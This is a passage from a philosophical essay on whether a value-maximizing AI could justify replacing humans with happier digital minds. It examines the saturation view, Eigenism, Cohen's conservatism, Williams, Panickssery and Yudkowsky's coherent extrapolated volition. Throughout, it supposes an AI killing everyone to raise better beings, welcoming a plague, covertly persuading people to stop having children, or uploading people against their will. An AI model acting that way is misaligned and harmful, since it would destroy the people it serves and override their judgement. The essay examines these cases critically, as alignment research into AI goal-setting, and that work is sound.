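Humans do better under the second rule when they have one rival, but they lose everything when they have 100. This happens because the two curves differ in steepness at zero. The square root is infinitely steep there, so the first small amount of resources spent on humans always adds more per unit than it would elsewhere, and the best division always gives humans something, however many rivals they have.

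The curve ln(1+r) has a slope of 1 at zero, so spending on humans adds value at a rate of at most 1 per unit. If one new kind took all 100 units, a further unit would add only about 0.03 there, so it would be worth giving some to humans. If 100 new kinds had one unit each, a little more spending on any of them would add value at a rate of 1.5 per unit, so humans would get nothing. With 100 units to divide, humans get nothing once there are 50 new kinds. They would get a share again if there were more wealth, about 2.7 units out of 1,000 with 100 new kinds.

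Nobody knows which curve is right. Forethought's toy example uses x/(x+1), whose slope at zero is also 1. Forethought expects value to rise almost in proportion to well-being until very many similar experiences exist. This near-proportional rise is closer to the rule under which humans can lose everything. New minds that resembled humans would make things worse for humans, because they would also have the kinds of experience that humans have.

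Variety also gives a strong reason to create beings unlike humans. MacAskill, in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, says that a future of joyful and very diverse lives might still achieve only a small fraction of what is possible if all those lives were human in origin. Shiller had already argued that designers could produce more variety with the resources humans use, and that if our species has some special value, a "token number" of humans in small communities would preserve it.

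Even a positive share might not go to anyone now alive. If the 100 units are what eight billion people use today, 0.11% would support about nine million, but the calculation doesn't require that they come from the present eight billion. Forethought states the principle that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of lives, or other bearers of well-being, with the same mix of kinds and levels of welfare. An AI could satisfy this principle by killing everybody and raising nine million new humans. Anyone who objects to that because of what the world contains has to value people because they already exist, and not only because they add variety.

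### Eigenism and the Shapley value

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, rejects impartiality more directly. He proposes that an agent should add up everyone's well-being, but weight each individual's by how much of the agent's own pattern that individual carries:

S = Σ c(i) · w(i)

Here w(i) is the well-being of individual i, and c(i) is their connectedness to the pattern, which includes memories, relationships and values. The rule is utilitarian if c is the same for everyone, and egoist if c is 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else. A government should use the pattern of its community. A mayor who sold Chicago's parks to pay for an ecstatic machine would betray the city, even if the machine's bliss exceeded the citizens' loss.

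Hendrycks measures connectedness with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among people who produce something together. Each person's credit is the average of what they add when they join the group, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

Suppose a community of three people, Mara, Ben and Cleo, has a pattern that contains 12 units of information. All three know the community's language, which makes up 6 units. Mara and Ben know a song that makes up 4, and only Mara knows a recipe that makes up the other 2.

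| Order of arrival | Mara adds | Ben adds | Cleo adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara, Ben, Cleo | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Mara, Cleo, Ben | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Mara, Cleo | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben, Cleo, Mara | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Cleo, Mara, Ben | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Cleo, Ben, Mara | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The result is the same as dividing each item equally among those who know it. Mara's connectedness is 6/12, Ben's is 4/12 and Cleo's is 2/12.

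Suppose we add trillions of barely happy AIs to the community. They share only generic things with it, such as its language, so they all divide the credit for the same few items. If generic items make up a fraction g of the pattern and each newcomer has well-being w, their total contribution cannot exceed g · w, however many there are. They also take credit away from existing members who are better off, so Hendrycks finds that adding them lowers the community's score.

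This is a good argument against replacement by sheer numbers. But the proof assumes that the newcomers are worse off than the members. Here they are better off, so adding them raises the score instead of lowering it.

Full replacement is harder to justify, because it loses everything in the pattern that isn't generic. If humans have well-being 10, the community's score is 10 before replacement and g · w afterwards, where g is the generic share of the pattern and w is the newcomers' well-being. Replacement therefore raises the score only when w is greater than 10/g. If half the pattern is generic, the newcomers need well-being above 20. If only 1% is generic, they need more than 1,000, which some super-beneficiaries might reach. Hendrycks also wants AIs to join the community gradually and learn its ways, which would lower the threshold. If they came to carry 90% of its pattern, they would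 need only a little over 11.

The formula also protects distinctive people better than it protects people in general. If Mara, Ben and Cleo each have well-being 10, the score is 10. If Cleo dies painlessly, the score stays at 10 because Mara and Ben inherit her credit for the language. If a newcomer with well-being 12 learns the language and takes her place, the score rises to 10.33. Ben's death would not lower the score either, because Mara also knows the song. Of the original three, only Mara's death would lower the score, from 10 to 8.33, because no one else knows the recipe.

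Real people are rarely as redundant as Cleo. They have private memories and relationships, some of which matter to their communities. Even Cleo's death would be a very large loss by her own reckoning, if not by the community's. Hendrycks also supports norms against harming persons, and he offers an optional version of the formula that gives extra protection to anyone whose loss would be irreparable. But that protection depends on whether others could reconstruct what is lost. He compares deleting 999 of 1,000 identical AIs to shredding 999 of the last 1,000 copies of *Hamlet*. If one happy successor learned Mara's song and another learned her recipe, neither would be Mara, but her death would no longer lower the community's score.

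How much weight humans receive also depends on whose pattern an AI uses. An AI that used its own might give humans very little weight, so Hendrycks proposes that AIs build long private histories with particular people and come to regard losing them as losing part of themselves. His illustrative estimates give a close AI companion 7% of a person's pattern and a foreign stranger less than a trillionth. An AI with similar weights would be devoted to its friends but would need other reasons to protect everybody else. Hendrycks hopes that different AIs would defend different people, but people without AI friends would then have the least protection.

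### Killing, preventing births and persuasion

None of these theories of value settles what anyone may do to improve the world. Shiller rules out force against people's wishes and doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide. Killing everyone would also fail to satisfy premise 5, because of the harm to people now alive.

An AI might not have that restriction. If its only goal were to produce the better world described in step 4, it would have no reason to wait for people to die of old age, unless waiting made the world better. A rule against killing would stop it from killing them, but would not change its view of the outcome. It would still have to welcome a natural plague that killed everyone, if the new minds were ready to take over. An AI would try to prevent the plague for people's own sake only if it cared about their survival, and not just about whether it killed them itself.

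If humans die out because they stop having children, nobody has to die early, so the survival term in U2 does not protect against this kind of extinction. Forced sterilisation would still wrong people who wanted children, and Shiller allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may permit them to have human children. But that right belongs to would-be parents and gives the species no claim. The philosopher Richard Kraut holds that there is a general duty to keep humans in existence for as long as the universe permits. According to *What Justifies a Future with Humans in It?*, he bases this duty on beneficence and on the goods available in human lives. If digital minds had more of those goods, the same reasoning would seem to support creating them instead.

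Births could also stop without anyone deciding to stop them. Shulman and Bostrom describe an economy in which digital minds multiply until wages fall to what it costs to run a machine, which may be too little for a human to live on. An equal basic income for everyone would also shrink as the population grew. Nobody in this economy kills humans or forbids them to have children, so rules against those acts would not prevent the outcome. To avoid it, humans would need a share of resources that did not depend on their wages or their numbers.

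Persuasion seems the least objectionable means. A superintelligence that honestly argued everyone out of having children would need the replacement argument, or something like it, to be right, whereas killing people would wrong them whether or not the argument was right. But a very capable AI might be able to convince people of a bad argument, or make them want children less without giving them any reason. Shulman and Bostrom's worry about designing new minds to consent applies here too. If an AI made people willing to die out by bypassing their judgement, their agreement would do little to justify the result.

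## Refusing to exchange existing good things for better ones

Shiller's argument for replacement assumes that only the quality of lives matters, not who lives them. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) rejects that way of thinking about anything valuable, human or not. The conservatism he defends is "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it.

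If human values include this bias, an accurate description of them contains the term for existing people that U1 lacks. An AI that followed that description would have some reason to keep us even if it could make something better.

### A college, a statue and a wedding dress

One of Cohen's examples is his own college, All Souls. If reformers could make it better at promoting research only by turning it into a different kind of place, Cohen thinks they should leave it alone. He would accept some changes, however. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) point out in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* that he wants All Souls to remain "what (but not therefore exactly *as*) it is". They add that the college has put in plumbing and electricity without ceasing to be All Souls, whereas turning the chapel into a gym would threaten its identity.

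Someone who would accept the reform cares about the value in All Souls but not about the college itself. Cohen describes two ways of caring about the thing itself. One is to recognize its *particular value*, which a thing has if people should value it as the particular valuable thing it is, and not just for the amount of value in it. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo could break up his David and use the rare material for a statue of Eve that everyone agrees would be more beautiful. On Cohen's view, Michelangelo should keep the David, and a visitor who had never seen it would have the same reason to want it kept.

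A thing has *personal value* because of its tie to the person who values it. A bride may keep her wedding dress even when she could have a much finer one, and nobody else need care about the dress. Many things have both particular and personal value. A child has particular value that any stranger ought to recognise, and personal value to her parents that strangers don't share.

Neither kind of value is absolute. In another example from Pugh and colleagues, a family refuses to exchange its slow, arthritic dog for a friendlier puppy. If the old dog were blind, deaf and in pain, it might be right to put her down, but the family should still be sorry to lose her. Cohen declined to say how strong the bias ought to be. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes him asking readers not to expect him to weigh this truth against conflicting ones.

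The philosopher Ralf Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that reprinted the essay, expresses the bias as a threshold. Let x and y be the ordinary value of an existing thing and of its replacement, and let Δ(x) be the extra value the existing thing has as a particular. The exchange is worth making only if

y − x > Δ(x)

If an existing person's life is worth 100 and Δ is 10, a successor's life must be worth more than 110 to justify the exchange. This rule is U2 with λ set to 10, except that Cohen would also apply it to colleges and statues.

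Bader asks how Δ depends on x, and the answer affects how well unhappy people are protected. Suppose Δ is a flat 20. Someone whose life is worth 100 is then safe from replacement by any successor worth up to 120, and someone whose life is worth 30 is safe up to 50. If Δ is instead a fifth of x, the happier person has the same protection, but the unhappier one is safe only up to 36. The flat version is closer to the ordinary belief that an unhappy person has as much right to go on living as anyone else.

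Cohen's bias can also give people a reason to rescue existing good things, not just leave them alone. An AI with this bias would try to stop a natural plague, even one that made room for better minds. But on Bader's reading, the extra value of existing things goes into the same sum as everything else. Smashing one statue to save two equally good ones would then be an improvement, and so would killing one person to save two, if nothing else counted.

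### Whether the bias is a separate part of human values

Yudkowsky tests whether an item can be dropped from the list of human values by asking how a powerful agent would behave if it cared only about whatever the item supposedly reduces to. Some explanations of Cohen's cases do poorly on this test.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, grounds the bias towards existing good things in attachment. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, even things of fairly neutral value, and breaking an attachment is painful. That gives a reason to favour something a person is attached to over something nobody is attached to. But if the pain were the only reason, an AI could avoid causing it by killing everyone in the same instant.

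*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) considers a different explanation, in which a thing's historical significance is part of its value. The paper suggests that this lets someone who only wants the best outcome agree with Cohen about many of his examples, though it allows that people may feel a stronger reason to preserve such things than to promote them. Pugh and colleagues also think history explains much of our reluctance to replace things. If Michelangelo finished his Eve and at once saw how to make something better from the same material, few people would mind if he broke up the five-minute-old statue. But people are not like statues in this respect. Hardly anyone thinks it would be fine to exchange people for better ones, even though a newborn baby has almost no history and most adults have no historical significance.

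So the bias may well belong on the list in its own right. In that case the complexity of value would protect existing humans after all, because the full list would include a reason to keep them. But the protection would come from that one short entry. A hedonist who added Δ to a theory otherwise concerned only with pleasure would also have a reason not to turn living people into hedonium.

Including the entry doesn't settle how much weight it gets, either. On the earlier illustrative figures, reserving the solar system for people who want to stay on Earth means forgoing about 10^28 new lives for each person kept. A bias only strong enough to rule out one-for-one exchanges for slightly better replacements would make no practical difference at that ratio.

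### Each person, or humanity as a whole

Cohen was writing about humans as well as colleges. He describes a man who has been replacing defective bits of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and calls the scene "ghastly". He also says he would not want genetic engineers to remove all of our bad features, such as envy, because they are part of what makes humans the creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues quote him as saying that we have reason to preserve human beings as they are both because they exhibit a certain form of value and because "they are us".

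It matters a lot whether we want to preserve each human being or humanity. All Souls College has survived the death of every fellow it had in the fifteenth century. If humanity is valuable in the way the college is, it too can survive a complete change of members, and an AI could preserve it by killing everyone and raising new humans in the old traditions. Cohen's other example, from love songs, concerns individuals. People want someone to love them as the particular bearer of their virtues, so a lover who left them for someone more virtuous would have missed the point. This is a reason not to replace Helen with the improved partner in Yudkowsky's story. It is also a reason not to replace any of us, but only while we are alive.

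Pugh and colleagues doubt that the argument from particular value can extend to "humanity", because only particular humans exist. They exaggerate the difficulty, since a species or civilisation is no more abstract than a college, and people seem to care about the survival of languages and peoples as well as of individuals. But Cohen's readers have to decide whether they want to keep particular humans, humanity, or both, because wanting to keep one does not imply wanting to keep the other.

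His horror at the man with the artificial parts also makes his conservatism harder to combine with Fun Theory. If the bias preserves people as they now are, it counts against uploading them or making them much cleverer. Pugh and colleagues reply that improving something is not the same as replacing it. In their example, Charles takes a drug to reduce the pathological envy that is wrecking his marriage to Charlotte. She can hope the drug works without being disloyal to him, though she would be disloyal if she left him for a man who was never envious. They also think that slowing down ageing would conserve people, much as replacing worn stonework conserves a building. On this looser reading, the bias allows Yudkowsky's future for people alive today if they remain themselves while they grow.

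### Williams's aliens

In his lecture *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams defended humans' special concern for one another. His critics compare this concern to racism and say that moral concern should depend on whether a being is rational or can suffer. According to the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he called their view a misconception that involves trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

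*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) sets out Williams's argument that humans aren't important from any point of view outside human life, but neither is rationality. Critics may say they prize rationality because it matters to us, but being human matters to us too. Williams also points out that racists who try to justify themselves usually appeal to something other than race, such as made-up differences in intelligence, whereas people who say "it's a human being" generally treat that as reason enough.

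Williams then imagines aliens, wiser and better than humans, who conclude that the universe would improve if they removed either our prejudices or us. Someone who ranks beings by their rationality would find it hard to say why humans should resist. Williams compares the humans to an ethnic or cultural group defending its identity against another group that wants to dominate or absorb it. Their reason to resist is loyalty to their kind, and he thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011).

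The same article, which is about experiments on animals, argues that the question probably would not come up, because humans in science fiction often adopt a rule against interfering with less developed civilisations and truly moral aliens should be able to do the same. This is a fair point about how good successors would act once they existed. It is less helpful against an AI whose designers told it to bring about the best world, since that AI might not share its successors' scruples.

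The loyalty Williams defends is to humans in general, not only to existing people. It gives humans a reason to resist aliens or digital minds, but no reason to prefer eight billion living humans to eight billion happier humans who might replace them, since both groups are human.

The kind may also be less well defined than it looks. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu asks how people would react if they discovered that half of their neighbours were based on silicon, not carbon. He expects they would not much mind, and concludes that species is morally arbitrary. Grau replies that the example shows only that the *biological* notion of species is unimportant. People would still think of their silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being comes from living together, not from genetics. Grau's reply answers the objection to Williams, but if it is right, people might one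 day count uploads as human, and perhaps also digital minds that grew up among them.

### Panickssery's family

Nina Panickssery's essay *Why I Am Not a Successionist* (2025) replies to people who think that AIs ought to succeed humanity. She says they usually ask her why value should require biological humans. She agrees that such a requirement would be hard to defend, and she doesn't define value that way. She objects because she prefers her own kind, a preference she believes biology gave her. She also prefers her family to randomly chosen people with similar traits, and she would not kill or sterilise her family to make room for "smarter, kinder, happier people".

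The analogy shows that someone can grant every claim about the successors' merits and still refuse the exchange. It works less well as an account of what humans owe to strangers. Most people love their siblings as individuals and would still love them if a DNA test showed they were not biologically related, but they don't love eight billion strangers that way. Panickssery's partial answer is that people who disagree about whose family matters most can agree that everyone should be free to prefer their own. Since nearly everyone has someone they would refuse to exchange, a pact to respect all these refusals would cover nearly everyone.

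She accepts replacement in some circumstances. If human extinction were almost inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor. She also accepts extremely gradual improvement, provided that each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next. She therefore doesn't object to chimpanzee-like ancestors slowly becoming human, but she would have objected if those ancestors had raised llamas that became clever and good, peacefully sterilised their keepers and took over the planet.

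The table shows which grounds give a reason against each of several ways of replacing the people now alive. Any of these reasons could be outweighed.

| Ground | Better digital minds replace everyone by force | Happier humans replace everyone by force | Everyone chooses to have no children | Descendants slowly stop being human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's bias, applied to each person | Yes | Yes | No | No |
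| Cohen's bias, applied to humanity | Yes | Not if its traditions continue | Yes | Only if they break with the past |
| Williams's loyalty to humans | Yes | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Panickssery's preference for family and kind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if each generation endorses the next |

Williams's entry in the third column is uncertain because his aliens impose their plan on humanity. A people can have a right to resist conquest without having a duty to keep having children. Shiller rules out force, so the comparison with a threatened culture doesn't apply to his proposal.

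### Status quo bias

Psychologists and economists use the term "status quo bias", which Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defines as a tendency to prefer some state of affairs because it is the status quo. His first example is New Coke, which beat the original drink in blind tastings in the 1980s but angered Americans who did not want to lose the old one. People who reject better successors may be making the same mistake with higher stakes.

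Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised the Reversal Test to detect when such a refusal is irrational. If someone opposes both raising and lowering a quantity, they must explain why the present level is the best one. If they can't, they are probably biased. Someone who refuses to replace people whose lives are worth 100 with successors whose lives are worth 101 will certainly refuse successors at 99, so they must explain why 100 is ideal.

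A follower of Cohen can say that it isn't. She would be delighted if every living person's life rose to 101, or to 1,000. She objects to exchanging one person for another, in either direction, because either exchange loses the existing person. Nebel argues more generally that the reason for such a preference need not be the status quo itself. It can be a deeper reason that exists only because the thing does.

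Nebel also argues that if a person's reasons depend on their own preferences, we cannot plausibly condemn status quo bias, because in many cases the person would still have it if they were fully informed. This is a weaker defence, because on the same view there would be nothing wrong with someone who knew all the facts and felt no attachment to existing people.

A more troublesome objection, from Bader, is that the replacement will exist too. Suppose Δ is 10 for everyone. Before the exchange, replacing a human with a successor loses 110 and gains 101, a net loss of 9. Once the successor exists, it also has the extra 10, so in retrospect the exchange gained 111 and lost 110, a net gain of 1. The same observer ought to dread the exchange beforehand and be glad of it afterward.

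People often become attached to something only once it exists. A couple may have good reasons to wait a few years before having a child, but once the child is born, they may be unable to wish they had waited and had a different one. This does little harm in human life, but it would be dangerous in an AI that judged its plans by how they would look afterwards, because the AI could expect to approve of almost any replacement after making it.

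Bader concludes that giving a thing extra value does not make it irreplaceable. He finds it more promising to say that existing things have a status that others must respect. For humans, this status would limit what anyone may do to them, and the limit would not weaken as the number of possible successors grew. But it would not require an AI to stop the plague unless respecting people included rescuing them.

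### Earlier hominids and unjust institutions

*Homo erectus* could have used Cohen's argument to oppose the appearance of humans. If a bias towards existing creatures would have prevented humans from appearing, it looks like a bad guide to whether posthumans should appear.

But it isn't absurd to think that *Homo erectus* had a reason to resist replacement. As Pugh and colleagues explain, the value that the conservative sees in human nature depends on its being the one that exists, not on its being the best possible. A quite different nature would have had that value if evolution had produced it instead. We can be glad to exist and still think it would have been wrong to slaughter our ancestors to make room for us. For the most part, nobody had to make that choice, because parents had children slightly unlike themselves. A bias towards protecting each existing individual would not have prevented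 this gradual change.

Unjust institutions are an easier case in one respect, because Cohen wants to preserve only what has value, and he holds that justice always trumps the bias. A slave-owning society may have had beautiful manners, but nobody should have kept slavery to preserve them. But Pugh and colleagues use this exception for justice to argue that Cohen, who thought that nobody should be worse off through bad luck, ought to support genetic enhancement for people with fewer natural talents. If digital minds had equal claims to resources, justice might also require humans to give up much of what they own, though it would hardly require them to give up their lives.

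Bader asks whether there should also be a bias against bad things that exist. Such a bias can lead people to make things steadily worse. Suppose something is worth −10 but counts as −12 because it exists. Replacing it with something worth −11 then seems an improvement, but once the replacement exists it counts as −13, so something worth −12 seems better. After ten such replacements, the world contains something worth −20. Cohen can avoid this by restricting the bias to good things, though he would need to explain why existence matters only for them.

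### Whom the attitude binds

Personal value gives reasons only to people with a personal tie to the thing valued. If humans should survive because "they are us", that reason won't persuade aliens, and an AI could understand it perfectly without sharing it. Particular value is supposed to give everyone reasons, as the example of the statue's visitor shows, but someone who sees nothing wrong with exchanging the statue will say that only its beauty mattered.

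This would be a serious weakness if the aim were to persuade an AI with goals of its own, but it matters less if humans specify the AI's goals. An AI that takes its goals from human values should protect people for their own sake if that is what humans want, just as an executor carries out a will without sharing the dead woman's affection for her nieces.

It matters that humans differ among themselves. The philosopher Peter Singer answers Williams's question with "I'm on the side that does what is right", and regards species loyalty as a tribal instinct. One reader of Panickssery's essay said he had a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him and works hard to sideline it. A preference's biological origin is therefore a poor reason to keep it. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, makes a similar complaint about Williams. People who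 think humans are no more important than other creatures are also judging from a human point of view, so the question becomes which group loyalties are acceptable.

But Singer's answer depends on an extreme case, in which a fair-minded judge finds that removing our species is the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Cohen's bias toward existing good things can be outweighed, so a conservative might reluctantly agree. They would disagree about replacing humans with successors who were only somewhat happier, which Singer would consider an improvement and the conservative would consider too small a gain to justify losing people. This leaves open which of them humanity would side with after long reflection.

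### People not yet born

Bader explains that Cohen's bias covers future things that will exist whatever we do, as well as things that exist now. But whether the next century's children are human or digital depends on what people decide. Neither group is bound to exist, so the bias favours neither.

Bader develops the point with a case where someone will inevitably replace a thing and can only choose between two replacements of equal value. The bias can't favour either replacement, because it is certain only that something will fill the place, and the bias is then no longer tied to particular things. Likewise, it can't favour a human grandchild who may never exist over a digital mind who may never exist.

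Suppose the number of human births falls by a tenth each generation and digital minds take their place. After fifty generations, or about 1,300 years, human births are about half of one per cent of today's, enough for a population of around forty million. No one ever exchanged a living person for a better one, so a bias that protects individuals, like the survival term in U2, gives no reason to object.

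A bias in favour of humanity as a whole might protect humans. Pugh and colleagues note that a gradual change can still destroy what a thing is. A glass tower in the middle of All Souls College, for example, would be just as incongruous if it took a century to build. They call a change organic if it respects what was there before and keeps some continuity of form and function. They admit that this idea is hard to make precise, and it would be very hard to apply to humans, whose diet, languages, religions and average height have already changed.

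Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, gives conservatives a better reason to care about the unborn. He thinks people's attachment to what they already value gives them strong reasons to want the chain of human generations to continue in good conditions. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in a critical review of the book, lists four kinds of these reasons: interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. Reasons of interest arise because many activities are valuable only if humanity survives long after the people engaged in them. For example, a botanist who starts a two-hundred-year experiment with oak trees needs somebody to finish it.

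Digital minds could also finish the experiment, perhaps more carefully. Reasons of interest therefore favour successors who care about oak trees, whether or not they are human. Love of humanity is more particular, but people can extend it. The reader of Panickssery's essay who distrusted his own hardwired preference also suggested that people might come to love artificial successors as they love their grandchildren.

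Panickssery's own condition is stricter because each generation must both come from the previous one and have its approval. This excludes minds that engineers build from scratch, but it allows each generation of parents to edit their children a little further than the generation before did. She thinks she might even be willing to turn herself into one of her remote descendants, gene by gene, if she could stop to consider every step.

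## Coherent extrapolated volition: humans as the source of the goal

Peter Singer and a follower of Cohen disagree about whether to replace people with somewhat happier successors, but one might persuade the other if they had a few thousand years to argue. An AI that could predict the outcome could act on it today. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed something like this for moral questions in general. Under his proposal (CEV), a superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, and then do it.

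CEV is also his answer to the problem that human values are too long to write out by hand. He pictures human psychology as a sum of some 245 terms, one for each drive. A programmer who copied ten of them perfectly would leave out the other 235, which could easily include a weight on the survival of existing people. With CEV, the AI gets all the terms from people, so the programmer doesn't have to write any of them down.

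### From a wish to a volition

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A and his *volition* is box B, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would find people's volitions by modelling their minds, perhaps from readouts of their brains, and predicting what they would choose after certain changes. The procedure goes roughly like this:

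1. The AI models everyone now alive.
2. It corrects their mistakes of fact, such as Fred's about the diamond.
3. It lets them think faster and longer. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.
4. It makes them more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.
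5. It lets them grow up further together, since nobody forms their values "alone in a padded cell".
6. It looks for wishes that the resulting people share, and acts on those.

A wish counts for less if the AI can't predict it reliably, if it contradicts itself, or if the person as they are now could hardly understand it. Yudkowsky calls these defects spread, muddle and distance.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people share it. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and muddled preference shared by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one shared by 10%. He gives no formula, but suppose a preference's weight is its strength multiplied by the number of people who have it, then halved if the preference is muddled. Out of every hundred people, sixty with a muddled preference of strength 1 would contribute 30, while ten with a clear preference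 of strength 5 would contribute 50.

Where people's wishes conflict, the AI should mostly leave the matter alone. Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of people who all want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should stop a paperclip maximiser but not interfere with people's choice of toppings. If it finds no agreement about anything, it should shut down safely, and its programmers should suspect that they defined volition badly. The account also reserves CEV for a project's second AI, because CEV is much too hard to get right on a first attempt.

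Humanity may also agree to change the procedure, since Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point for finding out what people would like to run instead. He explained on the SL4 mailing list in June 2004 that the collective volition makes the decisions about the AI's own code, rather than being something outside the AI that the AI tries to satisfy. He added that it could decide to write something other than a Friendly AI, his term for an AI that reliably benefits people.

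### Kept, enhanced or succeeded

Coherent extrapolated volition derives the AI's goal from human wishes, so it needs humans to specify that goal. But the AI needs them only until it has modelled their minds. After that, it could carry out their volition even if none of them were still alive. Whether humans remain as bearers of value depends on what they turn out to want.

Yudkowsky expects humans to remain. He hopes CEV will give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and he expects direct voting to take over once people's decisions are wise enough to match their volitions. But this is his forecast of the result, and the six steps don't require it.

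Almost every step could change whether the answer is to keep the present population as it is, enhance it, or let successors take its place.

| Step | What might favour existing people | What might favour successors |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whose minds to model | Only living humans count | Future or possible minds count too |
| Knowing more | Digital minds turn out to feel nothing | Digital minds turn out to be conscious and very happy |
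| Thinking longer | Cohen's bias survives every argument | People conclude that it was status quo bias |
| Becoming who they wish to be | People wish they loved their families better | People wish they were free of loyalty to their own kind |
| Growing up together | Old friendships deepen | Digital minds become friends and family |
| Looking for agreement | A minority's strong wish to live blocks the change | Opposition is small or muddled |
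| Rewriting the procedure | The new rules include a right to life | The new rules let a majority decide |

Better information could settle whether people would choose enhancement or the status quo. If Anna agrees to an upload because she expects to wake up in the computer, but the upload would be only a copy, then she is mistaken about what her choice will get her, like Fred when he chooses box A, and the AI should not upload her. If the pattern view is right, many people who now refuse would accept if they knew this. But philosophers who agree on all the physical facts still disagree about whether the upload would be Anna, so better information may not settle the question.

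The fourth step favours neither side, because people differ in what they wish they were like. If Singer were more like the person he wishes he were, he would feel less loyalty to his species. Panickssery endorses her preference for her own kind, so she would presumably keep it.

Suppose that, after reflection, ninety of every hundred people favour successors, each with a strength of 8, and ten oppose them, each with a strength of 10. Under the simple rule above, the successors win by 720 to 100. But Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to block an action than to start one. He says that if our distant future selves attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, though it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If each unit of opposition counted ten times as much as a unit of support, the opposition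 would total 1,000 and the present population would stay.

Two days after drafting that rule, Yudkowsky made it optional. He worried that it would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to change, and thought a large enough majority might need the power to rewrite everything. With that power, the ninety could vote to abolish the tenfold weighting before voting for the successors.

### The wish to live, and other safeguards

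Yudkowsky lists "our wish to live" among the things that CEV takes into account. It is about as good a candidate for agreement as any wish, because nearly everyone has it, strongly and without muddle, and nobody needs an education to understand it. But CEV extrapolates it just as it extrapolates Fred's wish to kill Steve, and the extrapolated people may have a different view of whether their present selves should go on living.

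*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author, describes one way this could happen, taken from the philosopher Sobel. Someone who has known a vastly better existence may see their original self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the original would be better off dead. This judgement would be unfair, because it measures an ordinary life by how far it falls short of a marvellous one and ignores how good it is for the person living it. An AI might avoid the mistake by scoring lives on their own merits, but its designers would have to foresee the problem.

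The people in the models could also want to live themselves and care little about the originals. In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed about whether reflection preserves concern for beings much weaker than oneself.

Requiring agreement makes existing people safer, because replacing everyone is a drastic change and people stay as they are if there is disagreement. How much safer depends on how the AI combines people's wishes. Under Bostrom's parliamentary model, which Arbital discusses, delegates for different views trade votes and can use most of their influence on what they care about most. People who badly wanted to survive could concentrate on survival and let others decide how to use distant galaxies.

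But the same model can go badly wrong. If negotiations fail, Bostrom's version makes a randomly chosen delegate dictator. Suppose that 1% of people would use that power to create a hell, which everyone else considers 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 and an empty one 0, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to each of the others. They would prefer an empty future, so they would concede everything to avoid the lottery. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky credits this objection to Thomas Cederborg and agrees that it rules out starting from such a lottery.

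In some versions of CEV, a person whom Yudkowsky calls the Last Judge would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could then stop the AI but not adjust the result to their taste. In a version described on Arbital, the judge is a volunteer who might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nothing else they learned could get out.

A judge would probably reject a plan to turn everyone into paperclips, but what they would do about good successors is less clear. Yudkowsky wants the judge to be tolerant and broad-minded, because any good future will contain things that horrify us, as the America of 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800. One of his examples is everyone being uploaded "whether they like it or not". A judge who had learned to distrust their own horror might allow that, which would kill everyone if the copy view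 is right.

Arbital also describes a check by the people who contributed to the project. They might worry that 90% of humanity would, even after reflection, vote for a world where humans could own and hurt artificial people. So the AI also works out the contributors' extrapolated volition, which can only accept or reject humanity's. After a rejection, the AI tries again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else's wishes or welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors' volition rejects that result too, the AI shuts down.

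This filter removes selfish tyrants, but it would not remove somebody like Shiller, who rules out force and favours successors out of concern for how well lives go. The contributors' volition is also extrapolated, so a form of reflection that led humanity to stop wanting to survive might well have the same effect on the contributors.

In the 2004 document, Yudkowsky refused to write rights, such as a right to life, into the AI from the start. A questioner had worried that a majority might override rights that nobody should be able to vote away. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could learn about such rights only from people who believe in them, and that programmers who imposed their own list would be taking over the world. If he wrote down ten rights, he expected to get at least three wrong, and errors in an AI's founding rules could last forever. He guessed that humanity's volition would lead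 to a bill of rights in whatever replaced CEV.

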